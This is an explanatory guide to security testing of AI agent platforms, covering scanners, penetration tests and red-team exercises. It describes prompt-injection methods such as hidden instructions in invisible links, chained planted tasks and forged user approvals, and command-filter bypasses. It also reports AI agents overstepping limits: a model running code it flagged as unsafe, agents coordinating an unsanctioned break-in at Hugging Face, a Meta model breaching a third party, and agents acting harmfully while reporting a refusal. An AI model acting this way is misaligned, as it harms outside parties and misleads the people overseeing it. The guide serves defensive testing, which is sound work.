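Yang and colleagues at Tencent give three reasons, one of which is that most fingerprint databases predate AI software and so lack many of its products. Without an entry for Dify, for example, a scanner detects only an unknown web server and cannot look up its vulnerabilities. AI-Infra-Guard has its own rules for 75 components, with 107 for recognising them and 1,443 for their vulnerabilities. These counts describe scope, and Yang and colleagues do not present them as a detection rate. General-purpose scanners have also begun to cover agent software.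 Nuclei, a widely used open-source scanner, has a public rule for at least one Langflow flaw.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to aim to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE. Since April 15, 2026, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, it has done this promptly only for CVEs that meet certain priority criteria (NIST, 2026). The other CVEs still appear, but a scanner that relies on the NVD's product lists may be unable to tell which software they affect. A flaw in a little-known connector is unlikely to get priority. The scanner vendor Tenable claims in *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* that its checks do not depend on the NVD, and buyers could ask other vendors whether theirs do.

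Irregular version numbers also complicate scanning, because a scanner must compare a version with the fixed one to tell whether it is older. AI-Infra-Guard converts irregular labels before comparing them. The build number `b7824` from the model server llama.cpp becomes 7824, the development label `2.3.dev` becomes 2.3.0, and the release candidate (trial version) `1.0.0rc1` becomes 1.0.0. The tag `latest`, which moves with each release, becomes the highest possible version.

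The last two conversions could make the tool miss a flaw. If a flaw was fixed in the final 1.0.0, the release candidate may still have it, yet the tool would treat the two as equal. And `latest` means the newest version at the time someone downloaded it, so a server installed from that tag a year ago would appear newer than every fix released since. When a scanner can find only a label like these, someone should look up the actual build.

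The third reason is that the main risks differ. Classic web scanners look for flaws such as database injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. AI components more often lack authentication or leak keys through a badly placed configuration file. A scanner that checks for broken behaviour will miss an open Ollama server, because the server is working normally when it answers a stranger's request.

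Missing authentication is common. Of the internet-facing MCP servers that *Exposed by Design* tested, 91.8% had no OAuth, a standard way of authorising access. Some may be public on purpose, but that hardly excuses the 687 tools the study found that let callers run system commands with no access controls. Exposure is also a problem for OpenClaw, a personal assistant meant to run on its user's own computer. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing copies in March 2026. That figure is second-hand, but the causes listed are ordinary, including mistakes in container settings and users who deliberately opened access.

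### Verified, version-based and inferred findings

AI-Infra-Guard grades its findings by how good the evidence is, which other scan reports would do well to copy.

A verified finding comes from a rule that tests for the exposure directly. One rule requests `/.cursor/mcp.json`, where a coding tool stores its MCP settings, and reports a problem only if the reply is well-formed JSON. A stricter rule for `.env` files, which often hold passwords, requires something that looks like a real credential. Yang and colleagues call a verified match close to proof. A match on the JSON rule proves that strangers can read the file, but someone still has to check whether it contains a secret.

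A version-based finding means the detected version falls within the range given in a published advisory. This is the usual basis for CVE matching, and 1,356 of the 1,443 vulnerability rules use it.

An inferred finding depends only on the product's identity. The other 87 rules give no version range, either because the flaw affects every version or because precise information isn't available yet.

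If the clerk's server returned an administrator token to a visitor without a password, that would be a verified finding. A match between version 1.12.8 and IBM's bulletin is a version-based finding. If the scanner could tell only that the server was running Langflow, any CVE it reported would be inferred.

When AI-Infra-Guard can't get a version, it reports advisories based on identity alone to avoid missing any, so a fully patched server could be flagged for a long list of CVEs. Yang and colleagues' claim of near-zero false positives is therefore much more believable for verified findings than for inferred ones, which mostly mean an analyst needs to check the version.

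### Matching one version by hand

Vulnerability scanning depends heavily on package names and version numbers, and two sources differ on both for CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw, which was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. A February copy of the advisory in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, lists the affected package as `clawdbot` and the fixed version as 2026.1.29 (OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026)). *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package, versions &lt;2026.1.29-beta.1* (2026), from the security company Snyk, lists the package as `openclaw` and the fixed version as 2026.1.29-beta.1.

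Suppose a dependency scan finds `clawdbot` 2026.1.24-1 on a laptop. The name matches the OSV entry, so the scanner compares the versions from left to right. The year and month are the same, but 24 is lower than 29, so it reports the flaw. A scanner with only the Snyk entry would report nothing, because that entry lists the package as `openclaw`.

If another laptop has `openclaw` 2026.1.29-beta.1, neither entry produces a finding, because the OSV entry uses a different name and the Snyk entry lists this version as fixed. If someone configures the scanner to treat the two names as the same product, the entries conflict. A beta normally sorts before the final release with the same number, so this one falls within the OSV entry's vulnerable range. Someone then has to check whether the beta contains the fix, a prompt that asks the user to confirm a new gateway address.

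### Before and after a CVE exists

In vulnerable versions of OpenClaw, the control page accepted a gateway address from a link, immediately connected to it and sent it the user's access token. An attacker who got someone to open such a link could take over the assistant and run commands on the computer. The security company depthfirst, which reported the flaw, found it with an AI code audit that connected three steps in separate files, each harmless alone (*1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*, 2026).

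A version scanner had nothing to match before the flaw was public. A web scanner might have detected the outgoing connection, but only if it opened the page in a logged-in browser and tried a parameter called `gatewayUrl`. After publication, a version check is enough to detect the flaw, provided the scanner can reach the software. The attack works even on copies that accept connections only from their own computer, because the victim's browser makes the outgoing connection. A network scan can't reach those copies, so finding them requires a scan that logs in to each laptop.

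In a default installation of Langflow, one web address gave any caller an administrator token and another ran whatever code the caller submitted, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9198* (2026). A configuration check that requested the token without a password would have confirmed the token exposure before anyone assigned a CVE. Since the CVE was published on July 17, 2026, scanners have also been able to flag the vulnerability by matching Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* warns that attackers are reportedly using the flaw.

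After an update, a scanner that matches version numbers stops reporting the flaw, but auto-login was still on by default in 1.12.8. One of the two most severe flaws in October's bulletin reportedly came from an incomplete fix to the auto-login check. An operator who had tested the setting itself would have had reason to turn it off in July.

Flowise, another tool for building agents, includes an agent that reads CSV (spreadsheet) files. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) reports that an attacker could use a prompt to make this agent write malicious Python code, which got past a list of forbidden operations and ran on the server. Neither a version check nor a configuration check would have found this flaw before it was published. A code reviewer who distrusted such lists could have found it, and perhaps so could a tool that asked the agent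 to run harmless test code. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-70477, so a scanner only has to look for versions older than 3.1.3.

### Sending stock attack prompts

Most weaknesses in an agent's behaviour never get a CVE, so scanners test for them by sending attack prompts to the target, recording the replies and marking each one as a success or a failure for the attacker. The share of successes is the attack success rate. The best-known open-source tools for this are garak, PyRIT and promptfoo.

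In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, garak mainly tests models and only partly covers agents, while PyRIT and promptfoo cover both. None of the three identifies server software or reads a connector's source code, so they can't replace the scans described above. PyRIT and promptfoo can also hold multi-turn conversations, which can amount to an automated red-team exercise.

The way the prompts reach the agent matters too. Typing them into the clerk's chat window tests what a hostile user could do, but the hidden instruction in the Harlow Printing invoice arrives by email. To test that route, the tester has to put the attack text in emails, then have the tool send the agent an ordinary question that makes it read them. The test should run on a copy of the platform with a dummy ledger and mailbox, because a successful attack will send the mail.

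### How a judge marks the answers

The simplest way to mark an attack's result is a text rule, which might count the attack as successful unless the reply contains a phrase such as "I can't help". A text rule takes little compute and is consistent, but it counts a refusal in unexpected words as a successful attack. The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that receives the prompt, the reply and a description of success, and outputs yes or no. It can detect an unusually worded refusal, but it can also misclassify a reply.

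Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of marker matters in *When Scanners Lie*. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They marked each reply twice, with garak's default markers, which are mostly text rules, and with a judge model, Grok 4.1, so any disagreement had to come from the marking.

The two markers disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, check the marking in the unstable categories. Measured against GPT-5.2's marks, their method raised marking accuracy from 72% to 89%. A comparison with human marks supported GPT-5.2's marking, although most of the reference answers still came from a model. The researchers estimate that a reported success rate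 can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the marker.

Replacing text rules with a judge model therefore helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Security scans constantly change both the attack and the target model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models with human labels and found that a judge validated on one model's replies can become unreliable when either one changes.

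The method used to judge whether an attack succeeded can even reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a test of one jailbreak on two older models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a text rule judged the results, the jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged them, it succeeded 64% of the time on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. A company choosing the more resistant model would have picked Haiku using the text rule and Sonnet using ChatGPT.

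Success rates from different tools, or from different versions of one tool, are comparable only if the same marker judged the replies. A person should also mark a sample of replies in each category, including some that the tool counted as safe.

On an agent platform, the tester can often check whether an attack worked without asking a judge model. If the attack's goal is to forward invoices, the mail connector's log shows whether a message went to the attacker's address. AI-Infra-Guard similarly checks for canary strings where it can. The tester still needs a judge model or a person when the harm is in the wording, such as a summary that misleads the clerk.

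### When a clean result is wrong

A scan can come back clean because it missed the vulnerable system. Agent software is easy to install and forget, and an inventory of it goes out of date quickly. In *Exposed by Design*, 41.6% of the MCP servers found in one run had disappeared by the next, about 72 hours later. A company's own servers probably change less, but last quarter's inventory will still omit anything a developer has set up since.

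Search engines for internet-connected machines, such as Shodan and FOFA, can find some forgotten servers, but they can miss those behind firewalls or content delivery networks. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own method. Cloud bills, container registries and software lists from staff laptops help to find the servers these searches miss. The scan report should name every asset the scanner reached and every one it failed to reach, so that someone can compare the report with the inventory.

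A scanner can fail to log in without anyone noticing. If its password has expired, it may examine only the login page and report no vulnerabilities. A session can also expire halfway through, leaving the remaining pages untested. To catch either problem, the scanner should start and end by requesting a page that only logged-in users can see. Another good check is to install a harmless test package with a known CVE on one machine and confirm that it appears in the results.

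Outdated rules can have the same effect. Langflow's CVE-2026-33497 is a path traversal flaw, like the one in the attachment example, and lets a stranger download the key that signs login tokens. According to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), GitHub published the advisory on March 20, 2026, but the public Nuclei rule did not arrive until July 13. In June, someone using Nuclei with the latest public rules could still have received a clean result for a vulnerable server. A scanner that compared version numbers could have caught the flaw months earlier.

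Defenders were lucky with that flaw, because CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its users' machines, saw no attempts to exploit it until August 19. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that exploitation of another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, began within 20 hours of disclosure. A scanner that updates its rules once a week could easily lack a rule for such a flaw when attacks begin. The scan report should therefore give the dates of both the rules and the scan, and for a flaw this severe, an operator should check the version by hand without waiting for a scanner rule.

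## Penetration testing

After a scanner matches Langflow 1.12.8 to a security bulletin, a penetration tester tries to exploit the flaw to find out what an attacker could do with it on that server. The tester then looks for what else they can access from there.

That reach matters most where many customers share the servers. Suppose the accounts clerk's company rents its invoice agent from a supplier that hosts agents for several hundred companies, and the supplier is ordering the test.

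### Attackers, scope and rules

The supplier first names the attackers it wants the tester to imitate. These attackers start with different access, so one may easily exploit a flaw that another cannot reach.

| Attacker | What the tester starts with | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who sends content | An email address the agent reads | Make the agent leak data or misuse a tool |
| An ordinary user at one customer | A clerk's login | Open colleagues' files, use tools the clerk may not use |
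| A customer who builds agents | The agent editor and tool settings | Get out of the container where agents run code, reach other customers' data |
| The author of a connector or skill | Control of one installed package or MCP server | Steal tokens, steer agents through tool descriptions |

If the budget covers only two attacker roles, the outsider and the customer who builds agents are probably the best choices, because an attacker can take on either role without stealing anything.

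The scope lists the systems, accounts and addresses the tester may attack. It is awkward to write for an agent platform because parts of an agent usually run on other companies' machines. The supplier can't authorise an attack on the model provider, the clerk's mail host or somebody else's MCP server, so for each one the tester needs either the operator's permission or a harmless stand-in for the system.

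Rules of engagement set out what the tester may do to the systems in scope, at what hours, and whom to call if something breaks. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used a set that others could copy. Their rules limited testing to a list of approved networks and excluded the systems of vendors and cloud providers. They banned anything that could cause an outage, lock accounts or permanently damage data, along with phishing and other attempts to deceive staff.

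Penetration tests of agent platforms need a few extra rules. One should cap spending on the model, because an attack that traps an agent in a loop can run up a large bill. Another should list the tools the agent may use live during the test. If a planted instruction makes the agent email a real printing company, the tester has involved an outsider without touching that company's servers.

### What to tell the tester and where to attack

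A tester can start with only an address (a black-box test) or with source code, settings and network diagrams (a white-box test). Black-box testing shows what a stranger can find, including pages the supplier forgot it had published, but uses paid testing time on guesswork. Lin and colleagues say most penetration tests last one to two weeks, whereas a real attacker can practise in an ordinary account for months.

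A supplier with many customers should usually give testers its code, because a single missed flaw may expose every customer. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM had the code and an infrastructure diagram for one of the tests described below. They say they could have done the test without them, but having them sped up the work. A reasonable compromise is to withhold the code and any diagrams for the first day or two.

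The supplier's security staff normally know about a penetration test. If they don't, it becomes a test of the defenders, which the next section covers.

The safest place to run a penetration test is a separate copy of the platform. On shared servers, a mistake could crash the agents of other customers who never agreed to the test, or expose their data. The copy must match production in its software versions, model, settings and permissions, or a clean result means little. It also needs at least two invented customers, each with its own canary string in the mailbox, files and saved notes. If a tester logged in as one customer can retrieve the other's canary, the separation between customers has failed.

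Testing a copy of the production system won't reveal a firewall rule that someone changed by hand on the live system. A tester can look for such differences in a short check of production, without exploiting them. Lin and colleagues went further and tested a live network, which required constant supervision.

### From the attack to the retest

The tester maps the platform, picks a promising target, probes it and tries to exploit it, then repeats the process with any access gained. On an agent platform, the map should include the tools each agent can call, the outside content it reads and anything it saves between sessions. One failed injection proves little, and an attack that works once in ten tries is still serious if the attacker can send ten emails. The tester should therefore try each promising attack several times with different wording and record the number of attempts.

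Testers should take only the least harmful step needed to prove a vulnerability's impact. To show that they can run commands on a server, they can create an empty file with an agreed name. To show that a database is open, they need only one invented customer's record.

Passwords found during a test need more care. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies, carried out by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. The reviewers recommend recording where a credential came from, who owns it, where the tester may try it, when it expires and how to check it. Their advice is for AI testers, but it suits human testers just as well.

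The reviewers also want testing systems to restore every file, service, permission and scheduled task they changed, and want someone to measure whether the clean-up worked. One study in the review found that web content could plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they carried over into later sessions and other sites. A tester who plants instructions this way therefore has to remove them too.

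For each finding, the penetration test report should give the attacker's starting access, the steps, the number of attempts, the model version, what the tester reached and a proposed fix. It should also distinguish data the tester could have reached from data the tester actually opened or copied. The section on success criteria discusses what readers can conclude from a report without critical findings.

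After the supplier fixes a flaw, the tester attacks again. The retest should include variants of the original attack, because a filter that blocks one hidden sentence may let a reworded one through. Where success depends on how the model responds, the retest should also include enough attempts to distinguish a real fix from a chance refusal.

### IBM's test of a GitHub assistant

Eykholt and colleagues describe two 2025 penetration tests of proprietary agent products. One might expect such products to have fewer or subtler flaws than open-source agents because of stricter coding standards and formal reviews.

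The first product was an assistant for GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss faults in threads called issues. When a repository's owner added a special tag to an issue, the assistant copied the repository to its own server. One or more agents then looked for the cause, and the assistant posted a proposed fix. If the owner had turned on editing, other agents wrote the new code, which the assistant could submit for the owner's approval.

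The testers worked on an isolated copy and imitated two attackers. A contributor could only read the code and open issues, while an owner could also edit code and apply the tags. Either might target the servers that ran the assistant or somebody else's repository, for example by getting the assistant to propose a fix that contained a new vulnerability.

A contributor's access was enough for both if an owner tagged the malicious issue. When an issue described an error that didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct, so the testers could invent an error and get the assistant to change its working copy to match. The original repository didn't change, but the proposed fix was then based on false evidence. The assistant's comments also gave detailed feedback on failed attacks, so an attacker could practise in a private repository before trying a valuable one.

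The testers got into the server through a tool for running commands. Its developers had limited it to approved commands, chosen from those the assistant often used in benchmark tests, and had banned certain options. But several approved commands have little-known features that can start other programs. The testers used these features to run their own commands, then made the server connect to their machine so that they could control the server directly. The assistant ran in a container, but from inside it the testers could still reach cloud storage that held copies of other subscribed repositories. On a live service, a single post by a stranger could therefore have exposed the code of unrelated customers.

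When the testers later asked what was supposed to prevent this, the developers first cited user approval. In their view, an owner who tagged an issue consented to anything the assistant did next. But the testers had hidden instructions in a link with no visible text, which GitHub displays as blank space. The assistant receives the full link, so the owner was approving instructions they could not see.

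The command filter failed because it compared text with fixed patterns. Once a command matched the approved list, the filter skipped the check for forbidden commands, so an attacker could run a forbidden command by attaching it to an approved one.

The team had also relied on the monitoring in its existing cloud infrastructure, which had previously hosted ordinary applications. This monitoring raised no alarm because the assistant's commands came from a trusted internal service. The system also didn't always record the assistant's reasoning and actions, which would have made a real attack harder to reconstruct.

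### IBM's test of an agent-building platform

The other product let users assemble chatbots from ready-made tools and publish them, much like the invoice agent's supplier. The testers imitated a user with ordinary access to the editor and checked whether they could get out of a chatbot and into the shared servers. They left malicious chatbots out of scope because anyone with access to the editor can build one, and that is not a flaw in the platform.

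The testers could run code on the server in two ways. The first was through a tool that ran Python code written by the model. When the testers asked for code that would give them control of the server, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The second was through a tool builder that accepted the user's own code. Its debugging page ran that code on request without involving the model, so the model could not have blocked it by refusing.

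Inside the container, the testers found the weak isolation noted in the section on scanning, along with security certificates, few limits on calls to the operating system, and access to sensitive resources on the host machine. Data left over from earlier sessions is the most worrying finding for a shared platform, because one user might be able to read what another user's agent had stored. The platform had few restrictions because it was meant as a playground, and its makers assumed that users would add safeguards before putting anything into production.

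Two products are a small sample, and Eykholt and colleagues don't give severity scores or describe a retest. The faults were ordinary, though, and better isolation would probably have limited the damage in both cases, even if the model had remained just as easy to manipulate.

To see whether agents had improved since, the IBM team examined the code and design of OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, as of February 2026. It had many more defences, including lists of approved users and tools, containers for running tools, and malware checks on skills. But its permissions apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which setting takes precedence, so a user can easily weaken them by accident. An audit may miss the error because it can't compare the settings with what the user intended.

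OpenClaw's main session runs outside any container by default, usually with all the privileges of the person who installed it. In a design review, Eykholt and colleagues raise the possibility that a planted instruction could make it rewrite its own settings and turn off its defences. They consider this risk a consequence of letting an agent act as its user, so a patch for one bug won't remove it.

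### Ten professionals and several AI agents

Human testers are expensive, which is one reason for the interest in AI agents that do the same work. Lin and colleagues compared the two on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, which the university already scanned every month and set deadlines for repairing. Ten professionals received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours of active testing. The AI agents included ARTEMIS, which the researchers built. It uses a supervising model to divide the work among sub-agents, and a separate module to check that each finding is relevant and reproducible before submitting it.

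The professionals found 49 distinct valid vulnerabilities. Each found between 3 and 13, including at least one critical vulnerability, so regular scanning had left many for people to find. Most participants found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. A client who had hired just one of the professionals for those ten hours would have learned of about a quarter of the 49 at best. This is a good reason to change testers from time to time or to use more than one.

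| Tester | Overall place | Reports | Valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 55% | $18 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | not given |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | not given |

The study's $60 an hour is a general figure for a professional, and the agents' costs cover only model usage. They exclude the researcher who watched each session and the IT employee who watched the network. The second-place finish and the low cost also come from different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second cost about as much per hour as a person, and nearly half of the cheaper version's reports were wrong.

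Participants ranked higher for technically difficult attacks as well as for severe findings. This is unusual, because clients have good reason to care about flaws that are easy to exploit. If only severity had counted, ARTEMIS would still have come second, but behind a different professional.

ARTEMIS could follow up several leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS was poor at using graphical screens. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over Windows machines through a remote-control web page, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. It also reported some failed logins as successful, because the server had returned it to the login page with a normal status code. Its weakness with graphical screens became an advantage on one old server, whose page modern browsers refused to open. The professionals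 gave up, but ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

The comparison has limits besides its size. The IT staff knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked. The targets were ordinary servers and devices, so the results are only indirect evidence about agent platforms. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so as of December 2026 the study is a historical baseline.

### AI testers in 2026

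In June 2026, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, using 300 servers built from 30 publicly known flaws. Each server had one vulnerable service and either one or three secure ones. The researchers gave 19 models standard tools and the server's address but no hint about the flaw. A model succeeded if it gained command-line control of the server in at least one of three attempts. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, and the extra secure services made little difference.

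One of the 30 flaws was in Langflow. It became public after Gemini 3 Pro's training data cutoff, but the model still exploited it using a ready-made attack it found in Metasploit, a widely used exploit collection. Operators who are slow to update therefore can't rely on a flaw being too recent for a model to exploit.

Nobody was defending the servers, and the test ended once the model controlled one machine, so the models didn't have to move on to other systems. All 19 models came out in 2024 or 2025, so current ones probably do better. *Big Enough to Break Out* (September 2026) finds that automated penetration testing is within reach of openly available models on ordinary graphics processors, so attackers don't need the leading labs' products.

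Counting the best of three attempts also hides how much results can vary between runs. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran each of four models 100 times against the same server, which had three deliberately weak services. The prompt named the stages of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. Claude's other 39 runs stopped because Anthropic's service was overloaded. The Qwen model usually failed because it declared the job finished too early.

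These are old and mostly small models, but the same calculation applies to any tester with a known success rate. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the Qwen model's 25% success rate, three runs give a 58% chance of at least one success, and it takes eleven runs to pass 95%. At a 56% success rate, four runs are enough to pass 95%. A buyer should therefore ask how many times an AI tester ran, especially in a retest, where a single failed attack could easily be mistaken for a successful fix.

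AI testers also have trouble with longer attacks. They handle individual steps well, the San Bernardino reviewers found, but often lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages. They may use outdated information or take plausible output as proof that an action worked. In one benchmark the reviewers cite, the success rate over a complete attack was 31%.

Some systems have done far better in the laboratory. Incalmo, which keeps its planning separate from its information about the network, reached its targets in 37 of 40 test environments, while its best rival reached them in three. On Lin and colleagues' live network, however, Incalmo stalled during initial reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid sequence of tasks. Without a trial on the real platform, a good laboratory score is therefore a weak reason to trust an AI tester there.

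Buyers seem to have become more cautious about AI-powered penetration testing. OODA Loop's *AI Decline?* reports on a survey in which the share of organisations willing to rely on it fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. Most preferred to combine it with human testers. The survey came from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and so has a commercial interest in the result.

### The break-in at McKinsey's Lilli

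On February 28, 2026, an AI agent from the security start-up CodeWall broke into Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 40,000 employees. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with a domain name and no login, and within two hours could read and change the entire production database.

The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepted requests. Twenty-two of them needed no login. One of those stored users' searches in the database. It handled the searched words safely but pasted the names of the data fields straight into the database command, so a specially chosen field name could change what the command did. This is SQL injection, an old and well-known flaw, though it is unusual to find it in field names. Error messages revealed a little more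 of the command with each attempt, and after fifteen attempts the agent was receiving live data.

CodeWall says the agent could reach data including 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, which the agent could also have changed. An attacker could have used this access to alter the advice Lilli gave every consultant without installing new software. The place where a platform stores its prompts is therefore a target for penetration testing in its own right. A tester can show that prompts can be changed by adding a harmless word to one in a safe copy of the platform.

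CodeWall reported the vulnerability to McKinsey on March 1 and says McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that the vulnerability existed and that the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

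Both accounts can be true. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that CodeWall's post does not distinguish the data its agent could have reached from the data it retrieved. The post also offers no screenshots or other evidence for its totals. The commentary still describes the flaw itself as credible, and McKinsey's quick repair supports that.

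Whether CodeWall had permission is harder to settle. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that CodeWall considered McKinsey's public vulnerability disclosure policy to be explicit authorisation. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) also places the attack within McKinsey's disclosure programme. According to the commentary, however, neither CodeWall nor independent reporting had confirmed that the programme covered Lilli's production systems. A penetration test needs an agreed scope, and no published document shows one here. A company can avoid this dispute by stating in its disclosure policy whether its agent platform is open to testing and whether AI testers may take part.

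Price also told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of model time, and that McKinsey's own tools and earlier penetration tests by outside firms had missed the flaw for more than two years. He was promoting a rival product, and the scope of those earlier tests is not public, so they may never have included the 22 open endpoints. A supplier can address that possibility with little effort by giving its next tester a complete list of endpoints and asking which ones the last tester tried.

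### Keeping an AI tester within its scope

An AI tester may continue past a login page that shows an unfamiliar company's name, where a human tester could stop and call the client. It may do so at machine speed and on several targets at once. AI testers are also vulnerable to prompt injection. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) warns that these agents take in content their targets control and turn their own output directly into commands. Someone who plants instructions on the target might redirect the tester's attacks at a third party. The risk is greater on an agent platform, where emails, tool descriptions and saved notes may contain many planted instructions, including some left by the tester.

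As with other agents, the limits belong in code, not in the prompt. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends filtering outgoing connections to keep the agent within scope, strictly limiting how fast it sends requests, and listing destructive commands it can never run. The IBM tests are a reason not to rely on the command list. A firewall that allows only the addresses in scope and an account without permission to delete anything are more dependable.

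The Alliance also wants a person to approve ambiguous or risky actions, and anything the agent does after breaking in, such as trying a password it found or moving to another machine. The person needs to see the exact command, since the GitHub assistant's hidden instructions showed that approval offers little protection when the approver can't see what they are approving. A person or different software should then check whether the action worked. The San Bernardino reviewers warn against letting one model both act and judge its own success.

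Lin and colleagues had a trained researcher watch each entire AI session while a member of the university's IT department watched the network. They had three independent ways to stop an agent: ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. No agent left its scope. A stop switch should also stop every sub-agent, because ARTEMIS had as many as eight running at a time, and somebody should try the switch before the test begins.

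Separate sandboxes are poor containment if the agents inside can still exchange messages. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, counts about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox.

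In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the model's unintended internet access to an error by Meta's testing partner. It was the third time in a few weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed an outside company, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. These were tests of the models' capabilities, not penetration tests for a client, but an AI penetration tester depends on the same kind of barrier to keep it within scope. Before the test starts, a person should log in to the AI tester's machine, try to reach an address outside the scope, and delay the test if the connection succeeds.

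## Red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, testers pursue a set goal, and they may test the agent's behaviour, the people who are supposed to notice an attack, or both. An agent's behaviour needs testing if the agent can receive text from strangers and its tools can do harm. The clerk's invoice agent meets both conditions. Testing the defenders makes sense only once somebody watches the platform's logs and has the authority to act, because otherwise nobody would be there to detect and stop the attack. The supplier in the last section, which hosts agents for several hundred companies, needs both kinds of test. The clerk's own company could test the agent as it has configured it, and ask the supplier how its last exercise against the defenders went.

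### Attacking the agent's behaviour

Testers begin by listing the harmful things the agent could do with its tools. The clerk's agent could forward invoices to a stranger, enter a false payment or open a list of salaries. Each goal should be an outcome that someone can check afterwards, such as "the ledger contains a payment to this account" rather than "the agent behaves unsafely".

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the red-team goals in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* from more than 60 security policies and regulations. Their platform imitates over 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, so an agent can misbehave there without hurting anyone. A company could similarly start from its own rules. For an agent used by its accounts staff, a good first list of goals would be the things those staff are forbidden to do.

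Testers next choose where planted content can enter and check who could realistically write there. Anyone can email the clerk, but normally only a connector's author can change its tool descriptions. Testers should also combine entry points. In one of Chen and colleagues' attacks, two items are planted on a to-do list, one to change the user's emergency contact to the attacker and another to send a deposit to the emergency contact. An instruction in a calendar note then directs the agent to work through the list. Each instruction looks harmless alone, so a team that tried them one at a time would miss the attack.

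Then the testers attack, study the failure and attack again. Chen and colleagues automated this with an attacking agent called DTap-Red. After each failed attempt, a model reads the record of what the target did and suggests a change. If the target never opened the poisoned email, DTap-Red might move the instruction to a tool description. If the target read the instruction and rejected it, DTap-Red might disguise it or add a forged conversation in which the user seems to approve it. DTap-Red gets up to ten rounds per goal. The fixed lists of prompts described in the section on scanning can't adapt like this.

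As a control, testers should also give the agent each harmful goal in plain words. When Chen and colleagues did so, almost all the agents refused, which shows that the later successes came from how the attackers presented the request.

Finally, testers judge success mainly by what the agent did, rather than by what it wrote. Chen and colleagues often saw agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK or Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) carry out a harmful action and then refuse the request in their reply. Anyone who read only the final reply would have recorded a theft as blocked when it had succeeded. The researchers suspect that these agents send several tool calls at once, which leaves the model little chance to consider the consequences of each.

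The same agent should also attempt a set of ordinary tasks. An agent that can't do its job will fail at many of the attacker's tasks too, and may look secure as a result.

### From the 2025 competition to the 2026 contest

Contests attract more attackers than one company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public competition in attacking agents, run that year by the AI security start-up Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants competed for money on Gray Swan's online platform, the Arena. In one successful attack, a participant posing as an ordinary user persuaded an AI medical assistant, over several messages, to look up another patient's records and disclose them. The organisers used participants' attacks in open benchmarks and live leaderboards.

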